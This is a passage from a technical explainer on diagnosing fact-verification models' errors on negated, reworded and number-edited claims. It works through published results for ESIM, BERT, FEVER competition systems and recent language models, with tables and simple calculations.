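| Always answer SUPPORTS | 50% | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always answer NOT ENOUGH INFO | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

For label-flipping pairs, 50% is the safer baseline, because a verifier can reach it without reading anything. Scores below 50% are also informative. Sanh and colleagues report that their deliberately weak model, a small version of BERT, scored 69.43% on FEVER but 43.10% on the Symmetric set. That is worse than guessing randomly between the set's two verdicts, probably because FEVER's cues often point to the wrong verdict in the crossed pairs.

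## Working out why a verifier failed

Suppose a verifier answers REFUTES to "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which the evidence supports. It may have learned to associate "not" with REFUTES, or it may have ignored "not" and judged the original, un-negated claim, which is false. Both explanations predict the same wrong answer, so testing this claim alone cannot distinguish them.

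Negating a true claim distinguishes a verifier that ties "not" to REFUTES from one that overlooks "not". For example, "Lily James has not been on TV" is false, so the first verifier gets it right and the second answers SUPPORTS. The error may also have a cause unrelated to negation, such as unfamiliar wording, evidence that the search missed, or a claim that the tester mislabeled.

| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts | Test |
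|---|---|---|
| Ties "not" to REFUTES | Errors fall on claims that were originally REFUTES, and the wrong answer is REFUTES | Negate without the cue: "Bullitt was directed by someone other than Phillip D'Antoni" |
| Overlooks "not" | The verdict is the same as before the edit, whatever it was | Compare the verdicts on the two versions |
| Unfamiliar wording | Rewordings that keep the verdict cause errors too | "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt" |
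| Missing evidence | Many NOT ENOUGH INFO answers, and accuracy recovers when the evidence is supplied | Supply oracle evidence |
| Wrong label | A person who reads the evidence agrees with the verifier | Relabel a sample of the verifier's errors and a sample of its right answers |

The relabelling has to include answers scored as correct, because a tester who rechecks only the errors will find the wrong labels that lowered the verifier's score and miss those that raised it.

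### What ESIM's 58% could mean

Several causes can operate in one test set, which makes an overall score hard to interpret. ESIM is a good example because Thorne and Vlachos gave it oracle evidence, which rules out a failed search. Its accuracy fell from 88.65% to 57.93% on simple negations. Three kinds of behaviour would have produced these scores:

| Behaviour | Expected accuracy after negation |
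|---|---|
| Understands the negation | About 89% |
| Answers REFUTES to every negated claim | About 50%, if half the original claims were SUPPORTS |
| Overlooks "not" | At most 11% |

The last figure comes from the 11.35% of original claims that ESIM got wrong. It is a maximum because some of those wrong predictions may have been NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is still wrong after the edit.

None of the three matches 57.93%, but several mixtures do. Suppose ESIM understood the negation in a share *p* of the claims and overlooked it in the rest:

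$$88.65\,p + 11.35\,(1-p) = 57.93 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.60$$

If it answered REFUTES to the rest instead, the share it understood falls to about a fifth:

$$88.65\,p + 50\,(1-p) = 57.93 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.21$$

If it answered NOT ENOUGH INFO to the rest, *p* is 57.93/88.65, or about 0.65. The same score therefore fits a model that understood most of the negations and one that understood few of them. Accuracy split by original verdict narrows the possibilities:

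| Mixture | Originally SUPPORTS | Originally REFUTES | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% understood, 40% overlooked | 58% | 58% | The original verdict |
| 21% understood, 79% answered REFUTES | 98% | 18% | REFUTES |
| 65% understood, 35% answered NOT ENOUGH INFO | 58% | 58% | NOT ENOUGH INFO |

These figures assume that ESIM was equally accurate on both kinds of original claim and that the two kinds were equally common. Thorne and Vlachos do not report the proportion of each kind. If 60% of the negated claims had come from SUPPORTS claims, a program that always answered REFUTES would have scored 60%, slightly more than ESIM.

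The split by original verdict would reveal a model that ties "not" to REFUTES, but it would not distinguish a model that overlooks "not" from one that falls back on NOT ENOUGH INFO. To tell those two apart, the tester has to record which wrong answer the model gave. A confusion matrix, which tabulates correct verdicts against predicted ones, shows both the split and the wrong answers, and it requires no new labelling. A small sample is enough to detect a gap as wide as 98% against 18%, because with 50 claims of each kind the standard error on each figure is at most about 7 points.

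### Rewording without negation

Some of ESIM's drop in accuracy under simple negation may come from unfamiliar wording. When Thorne and Vlachos reworded claims without changing their meaning, its accuracy fell 16 points, from 88.27% to 72.11%, which is about half the drop from simple negation.

Wording may explain less than half of the errors on negated claims. A simple negation changes less of the sentence than most of the rewordings do, so its wording should cause fewer errors. The two losses are also hard to compare because the reworded set includes NOT ENOUGH INFO claims and the negated set does not.

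The complex negations offer another check because they both reword and negate a claim. If the two changes reduce accuracy independently, the share of accuracy left after both should equal the product of the shares left after each one alone. The table calculates each share by dividing accuracy after the edit by accuracy before it.

| Oracle evidence | Reworded | Simple negation | Product of the two | Complex negation |
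|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| ESIM | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Decomposable attention did almost exactly as well on complex negations as it would if rewording and negation caused errors independently. ESIM did better than that, so rewording and negation probably made it fail on many of the same claims. This would make sense if ESIM struggled with simple negations partly because the sentences were unfamiliar. The evidence is weak, though, because both models scored close to 50% on complex negations, as would a model guessing between two verdicts.

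A tighter control compares two versions of one template that differ in a single word, such as "There is a movie called Bullitt which was directed by Phillip D'Antoni" and "There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni". If the tester applies both versions to the same SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims, any extra errors on the second come from the negation.

### Falling back on one verdict

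Athene and Papelo, two of the 2018 competition systems, each gave most of the edited claims a single verdict, which was SUPPORTS for Athene and NOT ENOUGH INFO for Papelo. Comparing each system with a program that always gives the system's most common verdict shows how much of its score comes from repeating one verdict. The figures for these programs assume that the correct verdicts are evenly split.

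| | Reworded | Simple negation | Complex negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always SUPPORTS | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Athene | 40.32% | 56.95% | 53.00% |
| Always NOT ENOUGH INFO | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Papelo | 58.61% | 42.87% | 30.02% |

Athene scored only 3 to 7 points more than the program that always answers SUPPORTS. This also explains why it was the only system that lost more accuracy on rewordings (28 points) than on negations (15 and 18). The negated set has two possible correct verdicts instead of three, so a constant answer is right more often there, even though Athene was no better at negation than at rewording.

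Athene's tendency to predict SUPPORTS could come from word overlap, or from SUPPORTS being the most common verdict in training. A tester can detect this tendency before any other analysis by counting how often the verifier gives each verdict before and after the edits.

### Evidence lost in the search

Testers without oracle evidence also have to consider whether the edits disrupted the search for evidence. Thorne and colleagues measured evidence recall, the share of the correct evidence sentences that a system found, on claims edited with all three kinds of hand-written rule.

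| System | Recall before | Recall after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 86.04% | 80.93% | 67.56% | 36.84% |
| HexaF | 80.78% | 75.98% | 74.67% | 51.35% |
| NSMN | 78.07% | 71.62% | 70.27% | 50.35% |
| Papelo | 71.47% | 50.00% | 75.58% | 57.26% |
| ESIM, TF-IDF search | 45.50% | 39.20% | 49.75% | 37.34% |

Four of the five systems lost between 5 and 6.5 points of recall and between 12 and 31 points of accuracy, so evidence they failed to retrieve probably explains only a small part of their errors. Athene had the best recall both before and after the edits, and the largest fall in accuracy. These systems mostly searched by matching keywords, and the edits mainly added common words such as "not" and changed the word order.

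Papelo lost 21 points of recall because it chose its evidence differently, using an entailment classifier to keep only the sentences that seemed relevant to the claim. After the edits it kept fewer of the right sentences, although 97.93% of those it kept were correct, up from 95.42%. If the classifier wrongly rejects a relevant sentence because the claim has been reworded, the system loses that evidence and predicts NOT ENOUGH INFO. The lost evidence and the wrong verdict then have the same cause, so supplying oracle evidence might not have helped Papelo much. Thorne and colleagues ran the oracle test only on the two baseline classifiers.

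A poor search can also make a verifier look more robust than it is. ESIM lost 23 points with oracle evidence but only 12 with TF-IDF search, because with TF-IDF it had fewer correct answers to begin with.

Many newer systems search by comparing vectors from a neural text encoder, and these encoders handle negation badly. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) found that MPNet, a widely used encoder, gave "Global warming is real" a similarity score of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

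MPNet scored 8.1% on NevIR, a search test built from pairs of contrasting queries, each with its own relevant document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random ranking scores 25%. An encoder that ignored negation completely would tend to rank the documents the same way for both queries and score 0%.

In fact verification, a search encoder that treats a claim and its negation as nearly the same does little harm to the search. The sentence naming Peter Yates as the director is the evidence needed to check both the *Bullitt* claim and its negation, so a search engine should return it for either. The harm comes if the verifier also treats the two claims as nearly the same. Truong and colleagues raised MPNet's NevIR score to 40.56% by training it to place a sentence closer to a hedged version of itself than to a negated one, so the encoder's weakness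 was partly due to a lack of suitable training examples.

### How much wrong labels can explain

Thorne and colleagues judged 89.5% of their sampled rule-generated claims correct, so fixing every faulty claim could raise a verifier's accuracy by at most about 10.5 points. ESIM lost 22.92 points with oracle evidence on claims from the same rules. Faulty claims could account for nearly half of that loss, but only if ESIM was marked wrong on almost all of them.

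Labelling errors are most likely to mislead in a diagnosis of cue reliance, because the errors from the published rules tend to look like a model reacting to "not". A modestly higher error rate on claims that were originally REFUTES may therefore come from wrong labels. A gap of 80 points, like the one in the mixture table, is far too large for wrong labels to explain.

### Flattening the cues in training

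A different approach is to remove a suspected cause and see whether the errors go away. Schuster and colleagues tried this by giving more weight in training to claims that break the usual pattern, such as SUPPORTS claims containing "did not". Each training claim *i* gets a weight of $1+\alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is zero or more. The weighted share of phrase *w* that goes with verdict *l* is then

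$$b_w^l = \frac{\sum_i (1+\alpha_i)\,\mathbb{1}[w \in \text{claim}_i]\,\mathbb{1}[y_i=l]}{\sum_i (1+\alpha_i)\,\mathbb{1}[w \in \text{claim}_i]}$$

They chose the weights to minimize the sum of the largest of these shares for each phrase, plus a penalty on large weights. Training then multiplies each claim's loss by its weight.

The weights almost erased the cues. The share of "did not" that went with REFUTES fell from 0.83 to 0.35, and for "yet to" it fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The effect on the verifiers was much smaller:

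| Verifier and test | Ordinary training | With weights | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, FEVER development set | 80.8% | 76.0% | −4.8 |
| ESIM, new Symmetric pairs | 55.9% | 59.3% | +3.4 |
| BERT, FEVER development set | 86.2% | 84.6% | −1.6 |
| BERT, new Symmetric pairs | 58.3% | 61.6% | +3.3 |

BERT's gain of 3.3 points amounts to about 24 of the 717 pairs and is only about twice the standard deviation of its score between training runs. If phrases such as "did not" were the whole problem and the weights had fixed it, BERT should have scored about as well on these pairs as on the development set, but it still scored 23 points lower.

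This does not show that cues were unimportant, because the treatment may have left the verifiers' reliance on them partly intact. For every 100 occurrences of "did not", about 17 are in claims with other verdicts. To bring the REFUTES share down to 0.35 by raising only those, each would have to count about nine times:

$$\frac{83}{83 + 17\times 9.07} \approx 0.35$$

A model learns less from nine copies of a claim than from nine different claims, and it may memorise the exceptions. The weights also balance each phrase separately, so combinations of weak cues can still predict the verdict. Training a claim-only classifier with the same weights would show how well the claims alone still predict the verdict.

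The method also cannot correct shortcuts that involve the evidence, since it computes the weights from the claims alone. A verifier that answers SUPPORTS whenever claim and evidence share most of their words will still do so after re-weighting. Many crossed Symmetric pairs can trigger this mistake, such as the claim that Tim Roth is American paired with the sentence calling him English. The small gain is therefore best read as a rough minimum for how much the cues reduce BERT's performance.

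### Current models on negated text

Language models that were not fine-tuned on FEVER have had little chance to learn its cues, although their pretraining text may include its claims. If these models still fail on negated claims, FEVER's cues are unlikely to be the main reason.

A tester can apply the same diagnosis to such models using the hallucination tests by Seo and colleagues. The table shows how many of the 1,200 examples the models got right after negation, out of 600 for each correct answer.

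| Model | Correct answer "hallucinated" | Correct answer "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 578 | 39 |
| Llama-2-7B | 504 | 78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 467 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 422 | 186 |

Negation reversed every label, so the texts in the first column were faithful before the edit. A model that overlooked "not" would still have called them faithful and scored badly. All four models instead got at least 70% of them right and did poorly on the other column, as expected of a model that leans towards "hallucinated" when a text contains a negation.

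It is less clear whether negation caused all of that lean. Before negation, Mistral's correct answers were split almost evenly between hallucinated texts (413) and faithful ones (427), which suggests that it did. But those counts imply an accuracy of 70%, while Seo and colleagues report an average of 63% on the same examples. The counts after negation do match the reported accuracies.

Better prompts did not remove the drop in accuracy on negated texts. Llama-3-8B was right on 73.6% of the original texts and 50.7% of the negated ones when the prompt included two solved examples. Asking it to reason step by step changed these figures to 73.9% and 50.7%. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 2.3% and 0.3%, far below what guessing between two answers would give. Seo and colleagues attribute the low scores to trouble following the instructions, so they are almost no evidence of how the model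 handles negation.

They also examined the models with the logit lens, a method that converts each layer's state into a prediction of the next word. The curves for original and negated texts were similar, so they concluded that the models barely register the difference. This is weaker evidence than the answer counts, because the curves show the probability of the first word a model produced, whichever word it was, and similar curves can come from opposite answers.

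Models fail differently in question answering, where they often seem to overlook the negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions, and the models often repeated their original answer. When they did change it, 87.2% to 97.8% of the new answers stayed in the same category as the original. The difference may arise because a verdict task includes a negative-sounding answer that a model can favour, while an open question does not. Results on negated questions therefore don't reliably predict how the same model will treat a negated claim.

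### Current models on changed numbers

Swapping numbers avoids negation words, so it tests whether a model compares the claim with its evidence at all. Aarnes and Setty supplied the correct evidence and compared several versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version only on ordinary claims and another on a mixture of ordinary and edited claims. All the figures below are for claims that were originally true.

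| Model | Original claims | Edits that keep the claim true | Edits that make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 86.35% | 84.92% | 62.80% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on ordinary claims | 95.83% | 95.78% | 8.65% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on ordinary and edited claims | 93.18% | 91.38% | 97.67% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, no fine-tuning | 78.12% | 80.28% | 73.96% |

The second row is close to what the overlooking explanation predicts. A model that repeats its earlier verdict would score 100 − 95.83, or about 4%, on the edits that make a claim false, and this one scored 8.65%. The debatable examples with "#" in place of the number do not explain the low score, since the model scored no more than 12.5% on any kind of edit. The same model without fine-tuning scored 62.80%, so it had some ability to spot a changed number and lost it when it was trained on ordinary claims. Aarnes and Setty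 conclude that this training taught it to confirm claims based on how they look instead of checking them.

A model that ignored the claim and judged only by the evidence would also get these scores. The evidence is the same before and after the edit, so the model would repeat its verdict. The researchers removed the verdict summaries from the evidence, but other wording in it could still hint at the answer. A classifier trained only on the evidence would show whether it does.

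Training on edited claims fixed the failure on these edits but introduced another. Aarnes and Setty tested the fine-tuned model on VitaminC pairs in which the claim stays the same and a number in the evidence changes. It got both halves of a pair right only 54.45% of the time, compared with 84.25% for the model without fine-tuning. For example, it labeled the claim that a film had "grossed more than $25 million" as supported by evidence of $24.9 million. It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal. Training on both kinds of data brought accuracy to about 98% on each test.

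When a tester diagnoses a verifier by retraining it on one kind of edit, better scores on that kind of edit do not show that the model now does the task properly. The tester also needs to try a kind of edit that the training did not include.

One of the edits closer to negation puts a minus sign in front of a number, so that earnings of 5% become −5%. GPT-5.4 Pro was right on only 39.22% of true claims altered this way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 53.85%. There were only 52 such claims, so the standard error is about 7 points. A natural explanation is that the models overlooked the minus sign. These results cannot be extended to "not", which is a much more common and noticeable way to deny something.

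Language models can also fail by giving no usable verdict, which trained classifiers never do. On a Spanish test set, Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning gave no readable answer for 75.6% of the 717 claims that had been edited from true to false. Its reported accuracy of 73.71% covers only the 175 claims it answered. Counting the missing answers as errors lowers it to 17.99%. Testers should report both figures because formatting failures and wrong verdicts need different remedies.

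### A stricter model or a better one

A model's accuracy on false claims can improve simply because it rejects more claims of every kind. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Verification Fails*, using claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. They wrote false claims in which the evidence supports the most prominent part but contradicts a less prominent one. On the chart claims, Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of these. GPT-5.4 fell from 92.5% to 87.7% on the chart claims, and by 5.4 and 2.0 points on the other two sets. Sampling error is about 3 points, so GPT-5.4's weakness is much less certain than Gemini's.

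To test whether the models had missed the relevant facts, the researchers listed those facts in the prompt. This did not consistently improve results, but explaining how the facts fit together helped. They concluded that the models could find the information but had trouble combining it. The same comparison would work for negated claims. If a verifier still fails when the prompt contains only the sentence that settles the claim, finding the evidence was not the problem.

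Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it. It rejected more false claims, but also more true ones. On a plot of true claims accepted against false claims accepted, Gemini's results under different instructions fell on a single curve, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same curve. Liu and colleagues infer that the two models differ mainly in how readily they accept a claim rather than in how well they reason.

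The equivalent test for a verifier that leans towards REFUTES on negated claims is to instruct it to read negations carefully. If accuracy then rises on negated claims that are true and falls by a similar amount on those that are false, the instruction has only made the verifier less likely to answer REFUTES. The tester can say that the verifier handles negation better only if accuracy rises on one group without falling on the other.
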